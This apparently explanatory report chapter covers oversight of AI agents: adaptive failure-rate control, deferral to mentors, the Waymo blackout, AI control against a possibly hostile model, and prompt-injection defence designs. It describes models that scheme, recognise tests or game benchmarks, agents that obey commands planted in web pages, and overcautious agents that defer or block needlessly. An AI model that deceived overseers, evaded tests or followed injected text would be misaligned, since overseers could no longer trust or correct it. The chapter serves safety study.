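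Suppose a coding agent can submit a thorough patch (utility 0.9), submit a small patch (utility 0.5), or leave the code alone (utility 0.1), which is the baseline. Based on the overseers' scores, the thorough patch has a penalty of 1 and the small patch has a penalty of 0.4.

| λ | Thorough patch | Small patch | Leave the code alone | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | Thorough patch |
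| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Thorough patch |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.10 | Small patch |
| 1 | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Leave the code alone |

The agent chooses the baseline over another action once λ reaches that action's advantage in utility divided by its penalty. This ratio is 0.8 for the thorough patch and 1 for the small one, so the agent leaves the code alone whenever λ is at least 1. The threshold λ̄ is the largest such ratio across all the situations the agent could meet, and above it the agent takes the baseline action everywhere. Overman and Bayati assume that the baseline causes no loss, so the agent is then safe, which meets the condition set by Lekeufack and colleagues.

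The threshold is finite only if every action except the baseline has a penalty above zero. If the overseers give a harmful action the same scores as the baseline, no value of λ can block it.

### How quickly the failure rate falls to the target

If λ starts at λ₀, which must be no more than λ̄ + η, the average loss after T steps is at most

α + [ (λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1 ] / T.

With a threshold of 1, a starting value of 0, a step size of 0.1 and a target of 5%, the bound is 5% + 11/T. This allows a failure rate of 16% after 100 steps and about 6% after 1,000.

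The extra 11 failures can happen. Suppose the agent has one harmful option, with a utility advantage of 1 and a penalty of 1. It fails 11 times in a row before λ passes 1. It then takes the baseline until λ drops just below 1, fails again, and from then on fails once every 20 steps. That makes 15 failures in the first 100 steps and 60 in the first 1,000.

In this example, the agent keeps failing even after it has ample evidence that the option is harmful, because each harmless step makes it less cautious. A long run of harmless steps could push λ below zero, which would reward the agent for departing from the baseline. Overman and Bayati prevented this in their coding test by keeping λ at or above zero.

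Starting at the threshold instead of zero would reduce the bound to 6% after 100 steps, but designers rarely know the threshold in advance. The threshold also depends on the overseers. If the harmful option's penalty were only 0.01, the threshold would be 100 and the bound would allow 1,001 extra failures, so it would give no protection over 1,000 steps.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this early learning by using data from a policy already known to be safe to calculate how far a new policy may depart from it while staying within a declared risk tolerance. The paper's experiments suggest that this can work from the start of deployment.

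### Results on coding tasks and text games

Overman and Bayati tested their method on 300 real software problems. For each problem, an AI agent wrote three patches with different amounts of effort, and ten weaker models scored them after seeing only part of the project. The researchers arranged for the most thorough patch to be bad in about half of the tasks. The other two patches were always clean, and the lowest-effort one was the baseline.

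| Rule | Bad patches selected | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the baseline | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its target failure rates but recovered little of the lost usefulness. At the 5% target, the agent submitted 15 bad patches and solved 43 tasks, compared with 36 for the baseline and 87 without oversight. A task counted as solved if the selected patch passed the project's tests, which a bad patch could do, so some of the seven extra solutions may have been bad patches.

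Part of the problem was the choice of baseline. The middle patch was always clean too, so a rule that always selected it would have submitted no bad patches and might have solved more tasks than the baseline.

In a simpler version of the test, the baseline was to defer instead of submitting a patch. At a 5% target, the agent submitted bad patches in 6.3% of tasks and deferred in 66%. In every task, two of the three available patches were clean, so in hindsight the agent never needed to defer. At a 20% target, it still deferred in 21% of tasks.

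The method adapted well when conditions changed. In another test, the share of tasks with a bad patch among the options jumped from 20% to 80% and later fell back. With a 5% target, the method selected bad patches at a rate of 6.7% before the jump, 6.1% during the dangerous period and 3.8% afterwards. When the overseers instead decided by majority vote, with a passing score that also adjusted to past failures, the rate rose from 8.8% to 18.2% in the dangerous period.

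Overman and Bayati also tested the method on two text adventure games in which some choices involve lying, stealing or hurting people. Each run lasted 100 steps, and the baseline was the choice with the fewest ethical violations.

| Rule | First game: violations | First game: reward | Second game: violations | Second game: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the baseline | 0.0% | 35.0 | 0.0% | 250.0 |
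| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

In the first game, the agent lost no reward at the 15% target, apparently because ethical choices often led to good results in the story. In the second, it lost about a fifth of its reward at the same target. At the 5% target, the failure rate was slightly too high in both games, but the bound allows this in a run as short as 100 steps.

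The baseline's perfect record follows from how the researchers measured loss. They counted only violations beyond those of the least harmful choice available, so an agent that took that choice had zero loss, even when every choice was bad. Regret uses the same subtraction, which guarantees that at least one action always counts as harmless. A player who must either betray a friend or rob a stranger still does something wrong, but the measured violation rate can be zero.

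In a simulation, an agent with either an adjustable or a fixed λ had to cross a grid without harming the animals there, whose numbers rose in summer and fell in winter. In one winter run, the agent with the fixed λ stood still for up to 33 steps in a row and visited 19 squares, while the agent with the adjustable λ visited 36. The adjustable agent also did more harm, 55 units compared with 19. Over longer runs in which both agents caused harm on about 22.5% of steps, the adjustable agent earned a reward of 70 and the fixed one earned 62.

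### What the agent has to observe

The update works only if someone learns whether each action caused harm. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that in many real settings this information comes late, rarely or from a judge that makes mistakes. Random errors in both directions matter little over a long run, but one-sided errors are worse. If a reviewer misses half of all bad patches, the system holds the observed failure rate near 5% while the true rate may be about 10%.

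Delays in discovering failures also weaken the bound. If discovery can take up to D steps, the bound rises by D/T. If a security flaw can go unnoticed while the agent completes another 200 tasks, the bound on the failure rate after 1,000 steps in the earlier example rises from 6% to 26%.

### When the baseline is not harmless

The theorem that Lekeufack and colleagues prove does not require a harmless baseline. The baseline can sometimes fail, as long as its average loss stays at or below the target.

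If the baseline action fails more often than the target rate, the agent can end up idle without being safe. Suppose the target is 5% but the baseline fails 10% of the time. Even when the agent takes only the baseline action, λ rises by an average of 0.005 per step, with no upper limit. After 1,000 such steps, it is about 5 above the threshold. If the baseline then stopped failing entirely, λ would still need about 1,000 more steps to come back down, and the agent would take only the baseline action until then.

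The baseline itself could cause failures, for example if a car stops on a motorway or an insulin pump stays off for hours. Designers would have to notice this themselves, because the update responds to every failure by making the agent take the baseline more often.

### Frequent small failures and rare catastrophes

A target for the long-run failure rate suits failures that people can repair. A software team that reviews its code may be able to tolerate a few bad patches in every hundred. The same target does not protect against an action that destroys the company's only backup, because the system becomes more cautious only after the backup is gone. Lowering the target does not solve this, since even with a target of zero, the bound in the earlier example allows up to 11 failures while λ rises to the threshold.

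Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, object to long-run averages because they "cannot retire an incident that has already occurred". They consider a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of a chatbot's released answers to fail an automatic check. A cluster of failures in the first month would breach the contract, however good the later answers were. Their method releases an answer only if the model's confidence exceeds a level certified using past evidence, and it withholds every answer when no level has been certified. With high probability, the failure rate among released answers then stays within a bound throughout the run. That bound is 5% plus a margin that shrinks as the chatbot releases more answers, and it covers only failures that the automatic check can detect.

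An average failure rate also doesn't show where the failures occur. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that fill in the fields of a command, such as the recipient and text of an email. A wrong recipient is usually more dangerous than a badly worded text. In the paper's data, about 12% of fields specified a target, such as a recipient or an account. If every failure occurred in those fields, a 1% limit on failures across all fields would allow a failure rate of about 8% in them.

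They therefore set a separate limit for each kind of field, but this requires enough examples of each kind. With n examples, the lowest failure rate their method can certify is 1/(n + 1). Certifying a rate of 1% takes at least 99 examples, and one in a million takes at least 999,999, which nobody has for a decision like whether an agent should delete a company's last backup.

Overman and Bayati say that their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should complement monitoring of individual actions. A company could use a 5% target for ordinary patches and apply a strict rule only to irreversible actions such as deleting backups, as with the lunar rover. It would need to be able to list those irreversible actions in advance.

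## Asking for help and the limits of the helper

An agent that can't show that any of its actions is safe can hand the decision to someone who knows more. Deferring is a permissible action as long as the agent can wait safely and somebody answers in time. The answer may also rule out some of the possible worlds in which the agent's other actions would be unsafe, so that it can act alone when the same situation recurs. Asking takes the helper's time, and an agent that must never be wrong can need a lot of it.

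### What it costs never to be wrong

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes a learner that may say "I don't know" but may not give a wrong answer. It starts with a list of hypotheses, one of which is true, and an opponent chooses the questions. If all the remaining hypotheses agree on an answer, the learner gives it. Otherwise it says "I don't know", hears the correct answer and crosses out every hypothesis that disagreed. This is the rule that an action must be safe in every plausible world, applied to predictions.

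Each "I don't know" removes at least one hypothesis, so a learner with 1,024 hypotheses says it at most 1,023 times. Some problems require that many. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 scripts on a server wipes the disk, and an agent has to judge each script before running it. Until the agent finds the dangerous one, it has to ask about every script it hasn't seen before, and in the worst case it asks 1,023 times.

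A learner that may make mistakes can follow the majority of its remaining hypotheses. Whenever the majority is wrong, the learner eliminates at least half of them. As *Binomial Weighting* explains, it therefore makes at most as many mistakes as the base-2 logarithm of the number of hypotheses, which is 10 for a list of 1,024.

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum analyzed the cases between these extremes in *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*. A learner that starts with H hypotheses and may make k mistakes needs to say "I don't know" at most (k + 1)H^(1/(k+1)) times. When only one mistake is allowed, a refined version of their method lowers this bound to about √(2H).

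| Mistakes allowed | Most times the learner says "I don't know" (1,024 hypotheses) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | about 45 |
| 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 |

The simpler version, which allows one mistake, shows how the learner can ask fewer questions. The learner asks only if at least 32 hypotheses disagree with the majority, so each question removes at least 32 hypotheses and the learner can ask at most 32 times. If fewer disagree, it goes with the majority. If the majority is wrong, fewer than 32 hypotheses remain, and the learner can finish safely by asking at most 30 more times.

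Allowing one mistake therefore removes more than 90% of the questions, but how useful this is depends on what the mistake does. In the script example, a learner could call every script safe and never ask for help, and its only mistake would wipe the disk.

In many problems, the learner can ask fewer questions because the hypotheses have some structure. Li and colleagues imagine a bar with one patron who starts fights and another who prevents them. With 20 regulars, a learner that memorised the result for every possible group might have to ask about more than a million groups. A learner that knows the pattern has 380 hypotheses, one for each way to assign the two roles, and asks at most 379 times.

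The number of questions an agent needs to ask also depends on who chooses them. Suppose a machine can carry any load up to an unknown limit, and there are 1,024 possible limits. An agent that could test loads in any order would find the limit in 10 questions by halving the range each time. But an agent at work usually has to take problems as they come, and if the loads arrive in the least helpful order, starting from the heaviest, each answer may rule out only one limit.

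These counts assume that the helper always knows the answer. If the helper can report only whether an action succeeded on one occasion, the learner needs many reports to estimate how often it fails. By Li and colleagues' formula for a biased coin, 738 reports are enough to estimate the rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, and 18,445 are enough to estimate it to within 1 point.

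### Learning from a mentor without causing a catastrophe

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) considers an agent whose mistakes may be irreparable. The agent can't learn by trial and error, because an action it has never tried could be the best or could be catastrophic. At each step it can instead ask a mentor, who shows what they would do.

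Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's chance of avoiding it over the whole run is the product of these probabilities. This product has to come close to the mentor's, which is a much stricter requirement than a target for the average failure rate. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each of 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance of avoiding it at all of them.

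The agent never observes these probabilities. It can learn only because Plaut and colleagues assume that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. They call this local generalisation. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and μ(x, a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe there, then for any other situation x′

| μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖,

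where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two situations and L is a constant. Unlike the pessimistic agent that deferred to a mentor, this one does not need to assign probabilities to world-models.

Local generalisation alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case if the share of steps on which it asks for help falls to zero, even if the mentor would never cause one. Their proof places all situations on a line and divides it into sections, where knowing the right action in one section does not help the agent predict the right action in the next.

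Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent meets a million situations but asks for help only 1,000 times. It has to guess in at least 90% of the sections, and about half of its guesses are wrong. Each wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but the agent takes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 0.001%.

The positive result requires the mentor to behave reasonably simply. The agent must know a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough for an ordinary algorithm to learn when no mistake is catastrophic. The agent then mostly follows the policies that have best predicted the mentor so far. It asks for help whenever the current situation is too different from every earlier one in which it saw the mentor take the proposed action. Learning limits how often the agent departs from what the mentor would do, and asking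 in unfamiliar situations limits the danger of each departure. As the run gets longer, both the total added risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help approach zero.

An agent can avoid catastrophe without achieving anything, so Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, added a reward. They prove that the same kind of agent can earn nearly as much per step as its mentor while asking for help less and less often, even if some of its actions are irreversible. For n-dimensional situations and a run of T steps, their bound on the share of steps where the agent asks for help shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table leaves out constants, which may make the real bound much higher.

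| Dimensions | Share after 10,000 steps | Share after 1,000,000 steps | How much longer the run must be to halve the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 16 times |
| 5 | 46% | 32% | 4,096 times |
| 10 | 66% | 53% | about 4.2 million times |

Real situations usually have far more than ten dimensions. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the number of requests then grows almost as fast as the number of steps, and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect that starting the agent with records of past behaviour could reduce the number of requests considerably.

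The agent must also measure perfectly how similar two situations are. In an example from the 2025 paper, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. But if the risk rose sharply above 3 mm, an agent that compared only the spots' sizes would treat them as similar and not know to ask for help.

Both guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, so they offer little protection if the mentor is reckless. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use the agent if no mentor is almost always safe. Both models also assume that the mentor answers every request immediately. The bounds limit the total number of requests but not how many arrive at once.

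### Gathering evidence before asking a person

An agent can reduce its helpers' workload by looking things up first. SafeCommit, Akewar and Ranjan's gate from August 2026, does this when no action is safe in every plausible world. It chooses the check that should eliminate the most worlds blocking an action, relative to the resources the check uses. Akewar and Ranjan point out that a general question such as "are you sure?" might settle nothing. If no check is worth making, or the agent has used up its allowance, it defers, escalates or abstains.

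Akewar and Ranjan's simulation also tested simpler rules.

| Rule | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed | No action taken | Checks per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the likeliest reading | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0% | 0 |
| Hold back if the leading readings are close | 19.2% | 48.1% | 32.7% | 0 |
| Make one random check, then act | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0% | 0.64 |
| SafeCommit with up to two checks | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0% | 0.55 |

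Holding back when the evidence looked contradictory prevented only about half of the unsafe actions, because a false memory can look more convincing than the truth. Random checks prevented far more. SafeCommit's advantage over random checks was greatest when memories conflicted, where it cut unsafe actions from 8.2% to 1.2%. Its rate of unsafe actions was highest, at 3.9%, when someone had planted a false memory.

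A stricter safety target required few extra checks in these tests. Lowering the target from 10% to 1% cut unsafe actions from 4.8% to 0.6% and raised the average number of checks from 0.50 to 0.68. Real checks may be slow or wrong, though.

The guarantee also covers only one decision at a time. If an agent makes 20 independent decisions and each has a 2.6% chance of being unsafe, the chance that at least one is unsafe is about 41%. Akewar and Ranjan suggest dividing a total risk allowance among the decisions. With a total allowance of 5%, each of the 20 decisions would get 0.25%, and the agent would have to rule out more worlds before each one.

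### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. The outage began shortly after 1 p.m. and affected about 130,000 customers at its peak, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city, where Waymo was running a large fleet of driverless taxis.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that this person gives advice and does not take control of the car. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power outage. But the outage also caused a spike in requests for confirmation. A backlog formed, and cars waited for answers in streets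 that were already congested.

More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) says they were stopped for at least two minutes. The Voice of San Francisco counts almost 1,600 "stoppages", so the figure may include some cars more than once. Crews had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

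KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

Each car's caution was reasonable by itself. Waymo says that it introduced the confirmation requests early on "out of an abundance of caution" and that they had worked in smaller outages. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure".

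In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith examines what the cars did while they waited. A "level 4" car can reach a safe state without a person's help. Smith argues that a car should not count as level 4 if it simply pauses in a lane of moving traffic where a human driver would not. On this view, waiting for an answer is acceptable only if the car can wait somewhere safe or keep driving safely in the meantime.

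### Why requests arrive together

In March 2026, Waymo told the city's supervisors that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. That may be plenty on an ordinary day. Suppose 1,000 cars each need one minute of advice per hour, at unrelated times. On average, about 17 cars need advice at any moment, and 30 operators could almost always respond without delay. If a blackout makes all 1,000 cars request advice at once, 30 operators need about 33 minutes to answer them all, although the number of requests in that hour is the same. A car that has been helped may also need advice again at the next dark signal, one block away.

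Staffing for average demand therefore works only if the requests are independent. Cars that run the same software in the same city are likely to need help for the same reasons at the same time. The event that causes the requests also tends to make help harder to get. During the blackout, traffic jams made it harder to reach stalled cars, and firefighters and dispatchers were dealing with a citywide emergency.

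Smith speculates about several ways such a queue can become worse. Operators may handle requests in a poor order, especially when cars block one another and have to move in a particular sequence. If the outage had also brought down the wireless networks, no advice would have reached the cars. The operators may also have answered, but the cars rejected every suggestion as unsafe. In that case, deferral would have left the permissible set empty, because the same safety check would still have blocked every action.

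People who review the actions of software agents face similar limits. Suppose 1,000 agents each take 60 actions an hour and ask a person about 1% of them. If each review takes two minutes, 20 reviewers can keep up. If a change to a shared tool makes 20% of the agents' actions unfamiliar, and they ask about all of those, they need 400 reviewers. An overall target for how often agents may ask does not prevent this, because the agents can meet it over a year and still overwhelm the reviewers in one afternoon.

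However, agents that become unsure for the same reason can often share an answer. A thousand cars asking whether the traffic lights have lost power need only one reply. Designers can also have an agent ask for help while it still has a safe place to wait.

### What Waymo and regulators did next

Waymo paused its service during the outage, after the mayor called its chief executive to ask for the cars to come off the road. It resumed service the next day and then changed the software to give the cars information about regional power cuts. A Waymo director said in March that the company could now send instructions to the whole fleet, so that cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Waymo also told the supervisors that it had given its hotline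 staff more training and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether this is enough. When the state's Public Utilities Commission asked in January how many cars had stalled, Waymo declined to say, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). At the March hearing, the company would not say how long the cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more capacity to respond.

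A 2024 state law required companies to have, from 1 July 2026, a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. This addresses the 53-minute wait, but a company could comply and still leave its cars waiting for advice. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Koopman wants regulators to also demand proof that robotaxis would cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could cut off communications as well as power.

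Three days after the phone rule took effect, Waymo cars blocked traffic in San Francisco again. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes how cars used up their charge idling in Fourth of July gridlock, so they could not get out of the way and stood in the road for hours. The cause was different from December's, but a single event again disabled many cars at once.

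According to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), Waymo filed two recalls in November 2026 to improve how its cars handle closed freeway lanes and intersections where a person is directing traffic. Wilkins does not link the recalls to the change in how often cars ask for help, but the intersection problem shows a risk of sharing answers between cars. During the December blackout, police officers directed traffic at some of the dark signals. An instruction to treat every dark signal as a four-way stop would have been wrong there, and every car that received it could have made the same mistake.

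## Oversight that treats the AI as a possible adversary

A robotaxi that asks about a dark traffic light has no reason to mislead the person who answers. Deferral works because designers can usually trust an agent's report of its own uncertainty. Some researchers worry about AI models that would not deserve this trust, because they have their own goals and behave well only while that serves those goals. If overseers have to plan for such a model, their worst-case set includes a world where the model proposes the most damaging action it can get approved.

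### An argument that leaves the model little to do

Taken to its conclusion, this worry leads to a very small permissible set:

1. Tests cannot rule out that a capable model is working against its overseers.
2. Any output of such a model may be harmful, however useful it looks.
3. Overseers should therefore accept an output only if a checker they trust can verify that it is harmless.
4. A trusted checker can verify little beyond what it could have produced itself.

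The model is therefore allowed to do little that the trusted checkers could not have done without it. A trusted checker might be a person, a simple program or an AI model too weak to deceive anyone. The stronger model was built for its extra ability, but that ability goes mostly unused, and few of the model's permissible actions are worth taking.

### Whether tests can rule out a hostile model

Passing a test is good evidence that a model is harmless only if a hostile model would probably have failed. Suppose overseers initially think there is a 1% chance that a model is hostile, and a harmless model always passes. If a hostile one would pass one time in ten, a pass lowers the probability to about 0.1%. If it would pass nine times in ten, perhaps because it can tell it is being tested, the probability drops only to 0.9%. Repeating the test adds little if a hostile model would recognise it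 every time.

The AI company Anthropic therefore uses several kinds of evidence to argue, in its *Risk Report* (2026), that its models are very unlikely to have undetected misalignment (goals or tendencies that conflict with what the developers intend) that is severe and pervasive. The evidence comes from experience with earlier models, training processes that Anthropic deliberately made adversarial, how it trained the current models and an assessment of their behaviour. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

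Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for the evaluation group METR. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

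The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but made no redactions.

These findings support the first premise as worded, but they also show why that premise does not settle the question. The reviewers judged the risk to be low without proof that the models were harmless. An agent with a pessimism level below 100% does the same when it ignores a sufficiently improbable world.

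However, limited capability is a temporary reason for confidence. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, the tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Overseers would have to reassess this for each stronger model.

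Overseers also lack a good way to estimate the most important probability, that the AI is hostile. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. Two careful overseers could therefore disagree about whether a hostile model belongs in the worst-case set, and no existing test would resolve their disagreement.

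### What a harmful output can reach

The second premise does not account for what the model is able to do. A hostile model that can only read a server's logs cannot wipe the disks, whatever text it produces. Overseers can limit the damage from most actions by restricting what those actions can change, without having to judge the model's intentions.

Coding agents already work this way. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs in a sandbox. By default, it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands, but cannot access the network. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar division for its own coding agent. The agent may read files and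 edit the user's project without a check, because version control keeps earlier versions and lets people review the edits.

This protection lasts only while the work stays in its sandbox. Once a company installs the agent's code on its own servers, the code can do whatever those servers allow. Overseers therefore need a strict check before installation, but not before every edit.

The argument that possible harm makes verification mandatory also depends on overseers accepting no failures. Calibrated Collective Oversight, for example, aims for a set failure rate instead. A low rate is more reassuring for honest mistakes than for deliberate harm, because a hostile model's rare failures might be the most damaging ones it can cause.

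### Checking can be easier than producing

The fourth premise is the weakest, because verifying an answer often takes far less skill or effort than finding it. For example, finding two whole numbers that multiply to 8,633 may take 24 divisions, one for each prime up to 89, but checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication.

The difference is much larger for formal mathematics. A short program can confirm that every line of a proof follows from earlier ones, even if no person could have found the proof. An untrusted model can therefore contribute results far beyond the abilities of the program that checks them. Proof checking also eases the problem posed by Rice's theorem, because overseers can reject any program that the model submits without a proof of its safety.

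This works when people can state exactly what the checker has to establish. They can do so for a theorem, but nobody has defined as exactly what it means for a software patch to do no harm. A patch may pass every test and still cause trouble in a situation the tests did not cover. Advice on a research programme is even harder to check, because the results may take years to appear. The argument therefore applies most strongly to open-ended work whose results are hard to judge and whose effects are hard to reverse.

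A checker can also answer a simpler question than the agent faced. Trębacz and colleagues give their reviewing model the "narrower job" of deciding whether a proposed action should run. Someone who could not write a database update may still notice that one targets the live customer database instead of the test copy.

AI control evaluations test safeguards on the assumption that the model may be working against them. Researchers who run these evaluations report safety at a given level of usefulness, because a system can be made safe simply by blocking everything.

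### How false alarms add up

Even an accurate checker can make an agent much less useful if it checks every step of a long task. If each check has a probability p of raising a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the chance of completing n safe steps without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

| False-alarm rate per step | 20 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 0.004% | practically 0% |
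| 1% | 82% | 13% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 98% | 90% |

A checker that approves 99% of safe actions would still interrupt 87% of 200-step tasks. For nine out of ten such tasks to run without a false alarm, it could wrongly reject only about one safe action in 1,900.

False alarms are rarely independent, though. Suppose a checker misjudges one kind of project, which accounts for 5% of all tasks, and rejects 20% of the safe actions there. If all tasks are equally long and the checker makes no mistakes elsewhere, its overall false-alarm rate is still 1%. But 95% of tasks run without interruption, while nearly all of the rest face repeated rejections. The same overall rate can therefore mean occasional delays for many users or an agent that a few users can hardly use.

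The share of tasks that finish depends just as much on what happens after a rejection. If every false alarm ends the task, a false-alarm rate of 1% per step means only 13% of 200-step tasks finish. If the agent finds another acceptable way forward half the time, the rate of false alarms that end the task falls to 0.5% per step, and 37% of tasks finish. An agent that could always find an alternative would finish every task, though it would take longer.

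### Agents that outside text may hijack

Some designers plan for a more limited adversary. They trust the user's request but not the emails, web pages and files that the agent reads while carrying it out. Language models do not reliably separate instructions from other text, so an attacker can plant a command in a web page and the agent may obey it. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

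Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from a worst-case rule. Once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings. They think that general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees of this kind. Their six designs therefore deliberately give up the ability to carry out arbitrary tasks:

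- **Action selector:** the model chooses from a fixed list of commands and never sees the results.
- **Plan, then execute:** the model commits to a list of actions before it reads any untrusted text.
- **Map-reduce:** a separate copy of the model reads each document and may return only a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no.
- **Two models:** one model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools. The first can pass on the second's answers without seeing what they contain.
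- **Code, then execute:** the model writes a complete program in advance, which can call isolated models to process text.
- **Context minimisation:** the system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply, so that commands hidden in the prompt cannot affect the reply.

One of their case studies is an assistant that finds and organises files, for example by moving every tax document into one folder. An attacker controls the contents of some files.

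| Design | What the assistant can still do | What a hostile file can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Full access to the command line | In principle, every task | Anything on the computer |
| User approves every command | Every task, with many interruptions | Anything the user approves by mistake |
| Fixed list of commands | Only what the developers foresaw | Nothing, because the model never reads the file |
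| Plan fixed in advance | Tasks whose commands do not depend on earlier results | How the assistant uses the commands in its plan |
| Isolated model for each file | Tasks that split into a small question about each file | How the assistant handles that one file |

How much these restrictions reduce an assistant's usefulness depends on the job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little from planning in advance, because strangers' messages should rarely determine which actions it takes. An assistant that queries databases loses more, since it can no longer read the results and decide whether they answer the question. Planning in advance is also only a partial defence. If the user asks the assistant to email today's schedule to a manager, a hostile calendar entry can still change the text of the email, though not its recipient.

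*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, an example of writing the code first. CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program and strictly controls where information may flow as the program runs. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL stopped almost every attack on AgentDojo, a widely used set of test tasks, while remaining highly useful.

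Li and colleagues argue that AgentDojo makes such designs look better than they are, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this. On a shopping site, for example, a checkout page may contain an instruction to log in first. The instruction comes from a third party, but the agent has to follow it to finish the task.

The table shows the share of these tasks that agents completed when not under attack. The last column gives the share of attacks that succeeded against GPT-4o in separate runs.

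| Protection | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | Successful attacks, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 51.7% | 60.0% | 10.0% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 36.7% | 33.3% | 11.7% | 0.8% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 11.7% | 11.7% | 3.3% | 1.7% |

CaMeL completed none of these tasks because its programs had no steps for what the agents would discover later. A checker that rejects everything would match its perfect security record on them. DRIFT also plans in advance, but it can approve some changes to the plan, which preserved more than half of the undefended agents' success with each of the four models. PIGuard, which scans incoming text for planted commands, often mistook helpful instructions for attacks.

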